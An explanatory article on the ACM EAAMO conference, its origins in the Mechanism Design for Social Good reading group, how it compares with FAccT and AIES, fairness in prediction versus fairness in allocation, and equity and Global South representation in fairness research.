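# ACM EAAMO and its relation to FAccT, AIES and the AI fairness field

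## The three conferences and the people they share

The ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms, Mechanisms, and Optimization (EAAMO) is a yearly academic meeting about how algorithms, markets and public programmes distribute things people need, such as housing, schooling, health care and work. It first met in 2021. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a learned society for computing, publishes its papers. Two older and larger conferences cover related topics. The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) covers how computer systems affect the people subject to them. The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) covers the moral, legal and social questions that artificial intelligence raises. Both began in February 2018. Researchers move freely among all three conferences, so it is not immediately obvious what EAAMO adds.

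### Two conferences from 2018

FAccT grew out of a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which had run for more than four years, and smaller workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency. In the press release for the first edition, FAT* (2018), as the conference was then called, expected over 450 people at New York University's law school for 17 papers. The organisers wanted to bring together computer scientists, statisticians, social scientists and lawyers, and their funding came from foundations and companies, including Google and Facebook's research arm. One of the two prize papers worked out how much accuracy an algorithm loses when it sorts people into two classes under a fairness constraint. The other examined a risk score for screening calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The conference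 took its present name just after the 2020 meeting, according to a note in FAccT's *Sponsors and Supporters*. FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 submissions for the 2026 meeting in Montréal, of which reviewers accepted 325.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's scientific society, founded AIES together with ACM. ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI) announced the conference in *New Conference* (2017), citing worries about value alignment, data bias, regulation and lost jobs, and inviting everyone from philosophers and economists to historians. The sponsors listed in AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) included IBM, PricewaterhouseCoopers, DeepMind's ethics unit and two nonprofits concerned with large-scale risks from technology, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute. Economics was part of AIES from the start,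 when Jason Furman, a former chairman of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, ran a strand on AI and jobs. But AIES mainly treated economics as a subject, the effect of AI on work, while EAAMO would take much of its method from economics. AIES (2026) named Google and IBM as sponsors of its ninth edition, in Malmö in October 2026.

### From a reading group to a conference

EAAMO began among people who study markets and incentives. In 2016 two graduate students, Rediet Abebe and Kira Goldner, started a reading group called Mechanism Design for Social Good, or MD4SG. Mechanism design is the study of how to set rules that produce a desired outcome when people have private information and may act strategically. In school matching, a standard case, a city asks families to rank schools and then assigns places. If the assignment rule punishes a family for ranking a popular school first,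 families will misreport their preferences, and the city will match children to schools using bad information.

The group held its first workshop in June 2017 at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC), where researchers had until then applied such tools mostly to things like advertising auctions, electronic commerce and prediction markets. Abebe and Goldner (2018), in *A Report on the Workshop on Mechanism Design for Social Good*, describe talks on refugee resettlement, health insurance, affordable housing and school choice. (They also date their group to September 2017, three months after the workshop that grew out of it, which must be a slip.)

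One of those talks shows the method well. Can Zhang and co-authors studied organisations that ship surplus medical products from rich countries to clinics in poorer ones. These organisations want to know which products each clinic wants most, but a clinic may gain by misstating its ranking. In the general case, the only rule that removes this incentive picks a clinic at random for each shipment, ignoring the rankings. Zhang and co-authors found that an organisation can do much better by not telling clinics what is in the inventory or who the other recipients are. The difficulty comes from the allocation rules and who knows what, rather than from predictions about anyone.

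The second discipline behind EAAMO is operations research, which uses mathematical models and optimization to decide how to use limited resources. Its problems need not involve strategic behaviour. At the first EAAMO, for instance, Adam Rumpf and Hemanshu Kaul presented a model for laying out a public transit network to give people equitable access to social services.

Irene Lo and Ana-Andreea Stoica joined the organisers, and by 2018 the initiative had added five more reading groups, on topics such as health care and online labour markets. It outgrew its host, and its 2020 workshop, the first to stand alone, drew over 130 submissions, Stoica recalls in an interview in Columbia University's *Mechanism Design for Social Good Started as a Reading Group*. She, Abebe and Lo then chaired the programme of the first EAAMO conference, which met online in October 2021. Two ACM interest groups sponsored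 it, according to *Invitation to Participate in the ACM Conference on Equity and Access* (Abebe, Lo and Stoica, 2021): SIGecom, the economics-and-computation group, and SIGAI, which had also helped to organise AIES. Since 2024, EAAMO has been the name of both the conference and the organisation behind it. By its own account, the organisation has more than 3,000 members and runs working groups all year. The sixth conference took place at Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich on 5–7 November 2026, with support from ACM, SIGAI, the technology company Protocol Labs and several Munich research institutions.

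EAAMO remains small. The bibliography dblp lists 19 papers in the first proceedings (*EAAMO 2021*), 38 in 2023 (*EAAMO 2023*) and 13 in 2024 (*EAAMO 2024*). EAAMO's *Accepted Papers* lists 32 titles for 2025, about a tenth of the number FAccT accepted in 2026. The dblp counts leave out the many EAAMO papers that never enter the proceedings.

### What the organisers ask for

The three calls for papers for 2026 all cover bias, privacy, regulation, labour and the environment, but they differ in their object of study. FAccT seeks work on the "sociotechnical nature of computing", meaning computer systems together with the people and institutions around them, and excludes papers that do not engage deeply with the social side. AIES focuses on AI and groups its topics around power and governance, ethical design, social institutions, work and global inequality, and the limits of AI. Only EAAMO's *Call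 for Participation* lists mechanism design, fair division and the allocation of scarce goods. It also lists redistributive mechanisms, market failures and supply chains.

EAAMO papers don't have to involve AI. The 2021 proceedings include a study of how to apportion seats in Chile's constitutional convention. The 2025 programme included work on the Rooney Rule, a hiring policy that requires employers to interview candidates from under-represented groups, and a paper on battery operators in electricity markets that would seem out of place at AIES.

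| | FAccT 2026 | AIES 2026 | EAAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting of papers | Six focus areas, by kind of inquiry | Five groups of topics | Six tracks, including theory, datasets and problem pitches |
| Length | 14 pages plus references | 10 two-column pages plus references | Free at submission, 14 pages in print |
| Proceedings | ACM Digital Library | AAAI Digital Library | ACM Digital Library |
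| What a non-archival paper leaves in the proceedings | An abstract | A one-page abstract with a link | Nothing |
| Paper under review at a journal | No, with some exceptions | Yes, if non-archival | Yes, if non-archival |
| Paper already published | No, with some exceptions | No | Yes, if non-archival and no older than January 2025 |

EAAMO's tracks, however, suggest that its contrast with FAccT is not sharp. In 2021 the organisers asked for techniques from "algorithms, optimization, and mechanism design". By 2026 artificial intelligence and machine learning came first in the list of techniques, and the tracks included "AI, HCI and Machine Learning" (HCI is human-computer interaction) and "Empirical Studies and AI Evaluation". Of the 32 papers in 2025, 13 were in the AI and machine learning track, five in applied modelling and three in theory. Five of the 13 papers in the 2024 proceedings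 test AI models, or the filters that select their training data, for bias, and a sixth discusses auditing itself. Any of these six could plausibly have appeared at FAccT, where evaluation is also the largest focus area, with 115 of 325 papers in 2026.

### Why economists need a non-archival option

That last comparison is a little unfair to EAAMO because computer scientists and economists publish differently. In computer science, a paper in a conference's proceedings counts as a finished publication, with much the same standing as a journal article. Economists publish in journals, some of which will not consider results that have already appeared in proceedings. An economist who published her best paper at a computing conference could therefore lose the journal publication her department cares about. A non-archival paper avoids this problem. Reviewers assess it and the author presents it,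 but the full text stays out of the proceedings, so she can still submit it to a journal.

All three conferences offer some version of this option, and AIES has done so since its first call. EAAMO goes further by accepting papers that are under review elsewhere or recently published, so it is a place to present work as well as publish it. In 2021 Abebe and colleagues explicitly welcomed papers already submitted, or about to be submitted, to EC. The organisers still prefer archival submissions from fields where archival conference papers are the norm.

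Sixteen of the 32 papers on the 2025 list are labelled "non-archival", whereas most FAccT authors have historically chosen the archival route. The share was highest, four out of five papers, in applied and quantitative modelling, the track closest to economics and operations research. In the empirical track it was two out of eight. Machine learning researchers also chose the non-archival option for seven of their 13 papers, perhaps because they had placed the work at a bigger conference. Journals therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The proceedings leave out much of the economic work that makes EAAMO distinctive, so they make the conference look more like FAccT than it is.

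### How EAAMO places itself

EAAMO's organisers have said little about neighbouring conferences. EAAMO describes its proceedings as an outlet for work that "may not otherwise fit in other publication venues", but doesn't name those venues. It lists FAccT, along with EC and the economics-and-internet conference WINE, among the "leading conferences" where it has given tutorials since 2017, which suggests that it sees FAccT as a partner. Stoica said the workshops became a conference because they had grown in size and scope and needed to better include economics, operations research, computer science, sociology and law. The workshops were leaving EC, their host, and nothing in her account suggests discontent with FAccT or AIES.

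None of these statements is a direct comparison, and the organisers do not seem to have published one elsewhere. Any contrast between EAAMO and the other two is therefore inferred from calls and papers, and should carry less weight than a stated purpose would.

### Shared people

The overlap with AIES dates from the first AIES in 2018, where Abebe showed a student poster titled "Computational Perspectives on Social Good and Access to Opportunity", a description that would also fit EAAMO. Lily Hu, who led an MD4SG group on fairness, had a poster in the same session. Goldner's own page lists her on the AIES programme committee in 2018 (Goldner, in *Service*). The printed committee list for that year omits her, but AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) lists both Goldner and Lo on the committee, with Stoica and Manish Raghavan, another MD4SG group leader, as auxiliary reviewers. Vincent Conitzer, who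 was on the AIES steering committee from the first edition, had spoken at the first MD4SG workshop in 2017.

The conferences share topics as well as people, and resource allocation has never been exclusive to EAAMO. The first AIES had papers on assigning housing to homeless young people, matching deceased donors' organs to patients, and kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors swap donors. Kidney exchange had also been a topic at the 2017 MD4SG workshop, and Bryan Wilder, a co-author of the housing paper, was later listed among the past leaders of MD4SG's working groups.

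Several of FAccT's senior organisers have published at EAAMO. Solon Barocas, general chair of the first FAccT, co-wrote papers in the EAAMO proceedings of 2021 and 2023. Sorelle Friedler, who co-chaired the programme committee for that first FAccT, is an author on EAAMO's 2025 list of papers. Two of FAccT's four programme chairs for 2026, Julia Stoyanovich and Michael Madaio, have also published at EAAMO, Stoyanovich three times. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer, Jain and colleagues, 2022), which reviews FAccT's own research, has five authors, four of whom have also published at EAAMO.

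MD4SG's organisers in turn took some of their central arguments to FAccT. In 2021, Abebe and the economist Maximilian Kasy published a paper there on fairness, equality and power, and Jessie Finocchiaro and colleagues, including Raghavan and Stoica, published one on connecting machine learning with mechanism design. Abeba Birhane, a former leader of MD4SG's group on data economies, was the first author of *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, published at FAccT in 2022. It surveyed papers from FAccT and AIES and judged their treatment of marginalised groups shallow.

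Nobody appears to have counted how many people publish at all three conferences, so it is uncertain how far the overlap extends beyond such well-known names. Because EAAMO publishes a few dozen papers a year at most, only a small minority of FAccT authors can have published there, though a large share of EAAMO authors could easily be FAccT regulars.

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) included all three conferences in *AI auditing*, a review of AI audits, meaning independent assessments of AI systems made to hold someone accountable. They searched by hand through the 2018–2022 proceedings of a broad set of seven conferences. The other four were AAAI's main conference, the Web Conference, and meetings on cooperative work and computational social science. Birhane and colleagues call FAccT and AIES the two emerging main conferences for this kind of work and report a separate figure for each,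 55 audit studies from FAccT and 40 from AIES. They combine EAAMO, which had only two years of proceedings in that period, with three of the other conferences in a total of 137 studies, so it is impossible to tell how many came from EAAMO.

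## Fair predictions and fair allocations

Researchers who move between these conferences use two ideas of fairness. In machine learning, fairness is usually a property of a classifier, an algorithm that sorts cases into categories, such as likely or unlikely to repay a loan. In economics, it is more often a property of an allocation, or who gets what. A system can do well by the first standard and badly by the second, and much of the case for a separate conference depends on how much this difference matters.

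### Two sets of definitions

Group fairness requires some statistic of a classifier's decisions to be equal across demographic groups. For a bank making loans, demographic parity requires approving the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who would repay. Predictive parity requires that the same share of approved borrowers repay in each group. These standards often conflict. If the groups repay at different rates, a bank that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equality of opportunity and predictive parity but not demographic parity, because it would approve a larger share of one group. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) recalls the best-known case, the news outlet ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants who did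 not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as high risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Yet the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to about the same risk in both groups.

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment, but it is hard to decide what counts as similar. An algorithm that compares applicants by their grades will treat two with the same grades as similar, even if one had to work much harder for them.

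Standards for fair allocation are based on what people want. An allocation among n people is proportional if each person considers her share worth at least 1/n of the total. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. Suppose a city has one flat near a hospital and one near a school. If the family with a sick parent gets the first and the family with small children gets the second, neither envies the other. If the city swaps the flats, each family still has a flat but envies the other.

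Economists also use a broader measure, social welfare, which is a weighted sum of how well off everyone ends up:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here u is a person's wellbeing, or utility, and w is the weight society gives it. Equal weights give the utilitarian standard associated with Jeremy Bentham. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives the standard economists name after the philosopher John Rawls.

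*Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) argues that machine learning typically treats fairness as a constraint, minimising prediction errors while keeping the gap between groups below some limit. Mechanism design typically makes fairness part of the objective, which is to maximise social welfare with the resources available. Because a constraint only has to be met, the machine learning algorithm doesn't search for the fairest solution. Most fairness definitions for classifiers also treat a positive decision as equally valuable to everyone who gets one, so a loan that rescues a family counts the same as one that hardly matters to the borrower.

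### A job ad that only men see

Online advertising combines both kinds of problem. A platform predicts how likely each user is to click on each ad, then holds an auction for the user's attention. For example, a job ad might have an accurately predicted click rate of 5% for both men and women. If the employer bids $1 a click, each view is worth $0.05 to it. If rival advertisers offer $0.03 for a man's view and $0.08 for a woman's, perhaps because fashion brands compete for women, the job ad will be shown only to men.

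The classifier's predictions are correct. The employer could reach women by bidding more than $1.60 a click for them, which is more than $0.08 a view at a 5% click rate. It would then pay at least $0.08 for a view worth $0.05 to it. The platform could instead subsidise the job ad by a little over three cents per woman's view, or change the auction's rules to guarantee a more balanced audience. Raising the predicted click rate for women above 8% would also work, but the prediction would then be wrong.

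Although the numbers here are invented, the mechanism is real. Finocchiaro and colleagues cite studies in which ads reached skewed audiences without any improper targeting by the advertiser. They also point out that platforms stopped employers from targeting job ads by gender because some had used this to discriminate, but that the restriction also prevents well-meaning employers from bidding more to reach women.

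Auction theory also has a gap, because it usually takes the predictions as given. If the platform had learned its click rates from years of biased advertising, an analysis of the auction alone would miss that bias.

### Fair by the employer's standard

The job ad shows fairness failing outside the classifier. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to the standard itself. In their model an employer decides whether to hire each applicant (W = 1) or not (W = 0). M is the applicant's "merit", by which they mean whatever the decision-maker cares about, in this case the revenue she would bring in. The wage is c. The employer wants to maximise

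E[W(M − c)],

the average, over all applicants, of revenue minus wages for those it hires. It cannot observe M directly, so it predicts M from the applicant's features and hires anyone whose predicted merit exceeds c.

Now suppose that prediction is perfect, that merit is either 1 or 0, and that the wage lies in between. An employer that cares only about profit hires everyone with merit 1 and nobody else. The average merit of its recruits is then 1 in every group, so it satisfies predictive parity and is fair by that definition, even if 90% of one group and 10% of the other get jobs.

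The result for predictive parity depends on the restriction to two levels of merit. In a later example in the same paper, a perfectly informed employer hires people with merit 1, 2 and 3 from one group and people with merit 1 and 2 from the other. The average merit of those hired is 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second, so predictive parity fails. A related standard, balance, still holds. It requires that people of equal merit have an equal chance of being hired, and an employer who looks only at merit always meets it. The general point therefore holds, though not for every definition of fairness.

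Kasy and Abebe draw three objections from this. One is that standard fairness accepts any inequality that "merit" can justify, wherever the difference in merit came from. *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* (Kasy, 2024) gives the example of a company that promotes whoever it expects to add most to profits. Its algorithm passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one will have children and the other will care for elderly relatives. An economist who defines bias as a departure from profit maximisation would have to conclude that the company is unbiased.

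Their next objection is that fairness covers only what happens inside the algorithm. Suppose half of each group has merit, one group starts with an advantage worth 1 unit of income, and a job is worth another unit. If a subsidy leads employers to hire everyone in the disadvantaged group, three quarters of people end up with 1 unit and one quarter with 2. Abolishing the subsidy makes hiring "fair", since employers hire on merit alone, but leaves a quarter of the population with nothing. The variance of income, a measure of its spread, rises from 3/16 to 1/2.

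Standard group fairness also ignores inequality within groups. The employer whose hires have an average merit of 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second could satisfy predictive parity by refusing to hire the weaker half of the second group, which would raise that group's average to 2. No one in the first group would benefit, half of the second group would lose a job, and inequality would rise.

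These examples are deliberately extreme, so Kasy and Abebe also ran a simulation on the COMPAS data. They compared the actual scores with scores adjusted to be one point lower for Black defendants and one point higher for white defendants, and with scores that predict reoffending perfectly.

| | Adjusted by race | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of high-scoring defendants who reoffend, Black / white | 67% / 55% | 64% / 60% | 100% / 100% |
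| Average jail time in days, Black / white | 49.1 / 36.9 | 53.0 / 29.5 | 65.9 / 42.9 |
| Spread of jail time, middle half of all defendants | 23.8 days | 25.0 days | 59.9 days |

Each column is fairer than the one before by the standard of predictive parity. But the racial gap in jail time nearly doubles from the first column to the second, from about 12 days to 23.5, and the overall spread more than doubles from the second to the third. The racial gap is slightly smaller under perfect prediction, at 23 days, although Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the races increases at each step. Their estimates also depend on the assumption, which they call strong, that scores are as good as random after accounting for a defendant's recorded characteristics.

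### Effects and power

Kasy and Abebe propose two other questions to ask about an algorithm. One is what causal effect it has on inequality. An auditor chooses an outcome that matters to the people affected, such as income or days in jail, and a measure of inequality or welfare. She then estimates how that measure would change across the whole population if the algorithm replaced the present way of deciding. Unlike an ordinary bias audit, this requires data in which similar people received different decisions more or less by chance.

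The other question is who has the power to choose the algorithm's objective. Kasy and Abebe measure part of this by inferring from decisions the welfare weights that would justify them. Suppose a treatment costs $1,000 per patient and would give Ann two extra healthy weeks and Ben four. A hospital that treats Ann but not Ben acts as if a healthy week were worth more than $500 for her and less than $250 for him. Such weights show whose interests a rule favours but not who wrote the rule or who could change it, so I think they measure the results of power more than power itself.

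### When a constraint leaves everyone worse off

Hu and Chen (2019) showed in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that a stricter parity constraint can leave both groups worse off, as well as the user of the classifier. Defenders of a constraint that hurt one group to help another could reply that this was its purpose, but that reply doesn't apply when both groups lose. Choosing the stricter constraint in such a case violates the Pareto principle in economics, which rules out an option if another is at least as good for everybody and better for somebody.

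Hu and Chen studied a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between positive and negative cases. The constraint limits how strongly group membership may be related to a person's distance from that boundary. Tightening the limit moves the boundary, and people cross it in an irregular pattern, some gaining a positive label and others losing one. Sometimes a tighter limit changes nobody's label and only makes the classifier less accurate by its own measure. It can also take away positive labels without adding any. Hu and Chen found stricter limits that were worse in this sense on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records.

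This result does not always occur, and it requires a constraint that binds, meaning one that changes the solution. Hu and Chen also analysed a convenient proxy for the usual fairness definitions, though they argue that the result extends to many similar methods. They measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who get a positive label, so a loan counts as a gain even if it ruins the borrower. Finocchiaro and colleagues criticise this same simplification in fairness research.

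Both groups can lose only if the total number of positive labels can fall, a further limit that affects EAAMO in particular. A city that fills all 100 of its available flats cannot reduce both groups' shares at once. The result is therefore most worrying for loans or job interviews, where the decision-maker can approve fewer people, and less worrying for the rationed goods that many mechanism designers study.

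### New York's housing lotteries

When goods are rationed, the harm may lie in who gets which item, even if no classifier is involved. New York City gives developers a tax break if they offer some new flats to low- and middle-income residents, and it allocates the flats in each building by a separate lottery. In *Design of Lotteries and Waitlists for Affordable Housing Allocation*, Arnosti and Shi study how well such a system does at targeting (housing the people with the worst alternatives) and matching (giving people homes that suit them).

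Someone who enters separate lotteries with poor odds will take almost any flat that improves on her present home, because she may never win again. Winners therefore end up in buildings almost at random. Arnosti and Shi (2019) note in *How (Not) to Allocate Affordable Housing* that this may put them far from their family or workplace. But people in worse housing enter more of the lotteries and so win more often, which helps direct flats to those in greater need.

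The alternative is a common lottery, in which each applicant draws one number that sets her priority for every building. Applicants with good numbers can wait for a flat they want, and those with bad numbers know not to wait. This matches people to flats better, but an applicant's need has less effect on her chance of winning.

In their report on the 2017 workshop, Abebe and Goldner summarised an early version of this work as finding that New York's system targets disadvantaged applicants effectively but matches them poorly. The full paper supports the claim about matching more firmly than the claim about targeting. Separate lotteries target need better than a common lottery when many eligible people have fairly good alternatives. If everyone eligible is desperate enough to enter every lottery, separate lotteries don't target need, and a common lottery does at least as well on both targeting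 and matching. Arnosti and Shi think New York is closer to this second case, because income limits exclude the better-off and the new flats are attractive. They believe a common lottery could improve the system with only minor changes to current practice.

Arnosti and Shi's argument is theoretical, but they cite simulations of public housing that point the same way. Giving applicants more choice was worth the equivalent of $2,572 per flat per year in a simulation of Pittsburgh and $1,557 in a separate one of Cambridge, Massachusetts. They warn that both figures may partly reflect how the researchers modelled applicants' alternatives.

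Both kinds of lottery apply the same rules to every applicant, so a check for unequal treatment wouldn't distinguish them, even though they house different people in different places. I think this is the best argument for the allocation approach, because it holds even if fairness constraints don't backfire.

### What the welfare approach leaves out

The welfare approach requires someone to choose how much weight each person's wellbeing gets. Finocchiaro and colleagues concede that economists' models rarely explain where these weights come from or what it means for one person's weight to be twice another's. At the 2017 workshop, Vincent Conitzer presented one answer, a voting rule that combines many people's views of how to trade one good or harm against another, but someone must still decide who votes. A fairness constraint is cruder, but a court or regulator can check it without first agreeing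 on the weights.

Mechanism design also tends to assume that people know their preferences and can report them. This is reasonable in school choice, where families can rank schools, but much less so in advertising, where the platform has to guess what people want and may guess less accurately for some groups than for others. Machine learning researchers have studied this problem by asking which groups have too little data, whom errors harm, and how a system's mistakes affect the data it later learns from.

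An allocation can also look acceptable person by person while discriminating against a group. Exact envy-freeness is often impossible, so designers settle for approximate versions that tolerate a little envy. An allocation can meet such a standard even if most of the people left slightly envious are Black. Conitzer and others have responded by extending envy-freeness to groups, so that no group should prefer what another received. This in effect brings group fairness into allocation theory.

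### Criticism from within the fairness field

Ideas have also moved in the other direction. In May 2019 the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), a US body that helps set directions for computing research, brought together fairness researchers and economists at Harvard, including Abebe, Hu and Chen. The resulting report, CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), warns that two algorithms with identical error rates can make mistakes about very different people, with large consequences for welfare. It also describes classifiers built so that no group would prefer the one used for another group, which applies envy-freeness to prediction.

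Kasy and Abebe published their critique at FAccT, as did Finocchiaro and colleagues, so it is not EAAMO's case against FAccT. The two conferences differ in emphasis. Allocation is more prominent at EAAMO, where the first paper session of 2025 was titled "Resource Allocation, Moderation, and Participation" (EAAMO, 2025).

Narayanan, who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, goes further than most of the economists. He argues that calling an algorithm fair is close to a category error, because fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including its staff, rules and appeals process. He thinks fairness statistics are at best diagnostics that may alert us to discrimination, and that nobody should impose them as constraints. Vendors of hiring software, for example, advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let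 outsiders test whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

Some of his remedies would fit in an EAAMO paper. He suggests that an agency with a fixed budget might do more good by helping more people than by paying for a more accurate model of who needs help most. He also notes that two students with the same predicted risk of dropping out may benefit very differently from counselling if one is struggling and the other plans to leave to start a company.

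But he doubts that anyone can write down the right objective in advance, as the welfare approach requires. Drawing on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, he argues that officials discover what they value by choosing between particular policies. His example is the allocation of donated organs, where the number of lives saved has traditionally competed with other considerations, such as how far a patient is responsible for her illness. He argues that algorithms have given more weight to the considerations that are easiest to add up, and that this large change in medical ethics took place with little public debate.

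## Access, structural inequality and the Global South

A fairness test for a lending algorithm covers the people who apply for loans and takes their incomes as given. It leaves out anyone who never applies because the nearest bank is a day's journey away. EAAMO's founders described their aim as improving "access to opportunity", which is broader and vaguer than fairness and includes both of these problems. This aim also gives EAAMO a reason to pay attention to the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, which fairness research has mostly neglected.

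### The 2018 agenda

In *Mechanism Design for Social Good*, Abebe and Goldner (2018) picked three areas where they thought algorithms and economic design could widen access: developing countries, online labour markets and housing.

They saw missing information as a central obstacle in developing countries. Crop prices in Uganda differed so much from market to market that a trader could profit just by moving goods between them, which suggested that farmers and buyers weren't finding each other. Kudu, a marketplace that runs on text messages, was designed to fix this. A farmer in a village texts what she has to sell and her asking price, a buyer in a city market texts an offer, and the system helps them trade. Neither needs a smartphone. Abebe and Goldner report that people across Uganda took it up and made many trades, though they don't say how much more the farmers earned.

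The farmer lost money because she didn't know who would pay more. A fairness audit would have little to examine in her case, because nobody turned her down and no algorithm misjudged her.

Abebe and Goldner also give the example of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people's phones and lets them decide how to spend it. Aid agencies have usually looked for the most deprived people. Abebe and Goldner suggest that better predictions could identify those who would gain most from the money, who may not be the most deprived. A family with some savings might use a grant to start a business, while a poorer one would spend it on rent.

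The second area, online labour markets, is closer to FAccT's usual subject, since an employer who sorts applicants into "hire" and "not hire" acts as a classifier. But before any employer chooses, the platform decides how many jobs a worker can see, which side may send the first message, and whether a profile shows a photo or past wages. Each of these decisions can raise or lower discrimination even if employers' attitudes stay the same.

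In housing, Abebe and Goldner connected research on lotteries and waiting lists with new data on evictions, which numbered an estimated 2.3 million in the United States in 2016. One study they cite predicted how families would fare under different homelessness services and found that reassigning the services could somewhat reduce the number of families who became homeless again.

### Three meanings of equity

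EAAMO's name also includes "equity", a term researchers often use without defining. *A Systematic Literature Review on Equity and Technology in HCI and Fairness* (Kim, Bai et al., 2025) examined 202 papers with "equity", "inequity" or a related form in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 54 of them (27%) define the term. The share was 40% among the 61 papers from fairness conferences and 21% among the 141 from human-computer interaction.

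The definitions are of three kinds. Some authors mean that people with greater needs should get more, as in a study of food donations that sent more food to needier recipients. Others mean that rewards should match contributions, such as the hours someone worked. Still others mean equality, either the same treatment for everyone or equal statistics across groups.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose a food bank has 90 boxes for two neighbourhoods. The first has 200 hungry families and supplied a third of the volunteers, and the second has 100 and supplied the rest. Dividing the boxes equally gives each neighbourhood 45. Dividing them by need gives 60 to the first and 30 to the second, and dividing them by contribution reverses those amounts.

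If equity means equality, it adds almost nothing to fairness. Several of the papers measured equity by demographic parity, which is already a standard fairness test for classifiers. Defining equity by need adds more. Kim and colleagues cite a LinkedIn paper that defines equality as treating every candidate the same. Equity, in that paper, also requires asking whether past barriers held some candidates back and whether the job's stated requirements are too narrow. Questioning the requirements challenges the employer's idea of merit, which Kasy and Abebe complained that fairness research takes for granted.

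Equity based on need does not guarantee access. A clinic that treats its sickest patients first is equitable in this sense, but a patient who can't afford the bus fare still goes without care. EAAMO does not settle on one meaning of equity. Its stated purposes include helping to define the term, and it acknowledges that both equity and access are hard to evaluate.

Of the 61 papers from fairness conferences, 40 came from FAccT. Kim and colleagues' table lists 12 from AIES and nine from EAAMO, but their text reverses these two numbers. Either figure is high for EAAMO, which had published only two years of proceedings when they collected their data in September 2023. But authors writing for a conference with "equity" in its name have an obvious reason to use the word, and Kim and colleagues found that some papers mention equity only as a motivation.

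### Whose data the fairness field uses

*WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) examined which countries' populations FAccT papers study. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the unusual societies that supply most of psychology's research subjects. The study reviewed 416 FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 and analysed the 128 that used data about people whose country could be identified. Of these, 84% drew only on Western countries and 63% only on the United States. Nine papers (7%) drew only on non-Western countries.

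One likely reason is that researchers reuse the same data. Seventy per cent of the 128 papers relied entirely on ready-made datasets. The most popular were Adult (23 papers), the census records on which Hu and Chen tested their result, and COMPAS (21 papers). Reuse can't be the only reason, because the data that researchers gathered themselves were only slightly less Western, and the difference was not statistically significant.

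These numbers probably overstate the Global South's representation. Septiandri and colleagues took their list of Western countries from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who counted Japan and South Korea as non-Western. A FAccT paper about Tokyo would therefore count as non-Western, even though Japan is not part of the Global South.

Other fields rely less on Western participants and data than fairness research does. At CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, 76% of papers with traceable participants used only Western participants, and 18% used only non-Western participants. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024) found that only 37% of papers at a conference on social media research relied entirely on Western data, possibly because social media datasets cover so many countries. Fairness researchers often need records of loans, arrests or hiring decisions, which are harder to get.

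There seems to be no newer count for FAccT alone. *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a review of the wider field, counted contributions by where the first author works and found that institutions in the Global South supplied only about 5% in earlier years. It reports an "almost 20% uptick" in 2023, which could mean that their share rose by almost 20 percentage points or by only about one point, a fifth of the earlier figure. The review cautions that the databases it searched may miss work that researchers in the Global South publish locally.

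AI ethics research can also overlook people for reasons other than geography. For *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) read the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 526 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2021 to see whether each discussed how an algorithm might harm some groups more than others. Forty per cent didn't mention any such impact, and another 31% did so only in passing. The share with no mention fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021, but nearly all the improvement came from AIES, where it dropped from 70% to 34%. At FAccT it rose from 12% to 22%, though the 2018 conference was so small that 12% was only two papers. Authors most often named groups defined by race and gender.

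Birhane and colleagues also object to research that leaves out history. They labelled a few papers "inadequate", including one that modelled how affirmative action in college admissions affects later outcomes. Its authors had stated that they did not try to correct for past injustice. Birhane and colleagues argue that this creates the illusion that a policy can be separated from the past that made it necessary. An economist might answer that every model leaves things out, and that a simple one can still show which admissions policy would narrow a gap. The dispute matters for EAAMO because its economists build models of this kind.

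### EAAMO's reach

EAAMO has worked hard to be international. In 2025 it reported having directors from six continents, and it had organisers for Africa, Europe, and the Middle East and North Africa. It has since appointed directors of partnerships for Africa, Latin America and Europe. It also offers financial assistance to people who could not otherwise afford to attend.

EAAMO's most unusual programme is the Summer of Science, which pairs indigenous students in Mexico with researchers who help them plan projects for their own communities. EAAMO sponsored eight women from the Huasteca region of San Luis Potosí to attend the 2022 conference. After two summers, a total of 28 students had taken part, each with a Spanish-speaking mentor, according to the Harvard magazine ReVista. EAAMO's *Equity in action* reports that the 2024 programme had 34 students, including some from the Peruvian Amazon.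 The students present their work as posters, so it isn't included in counts of papers.

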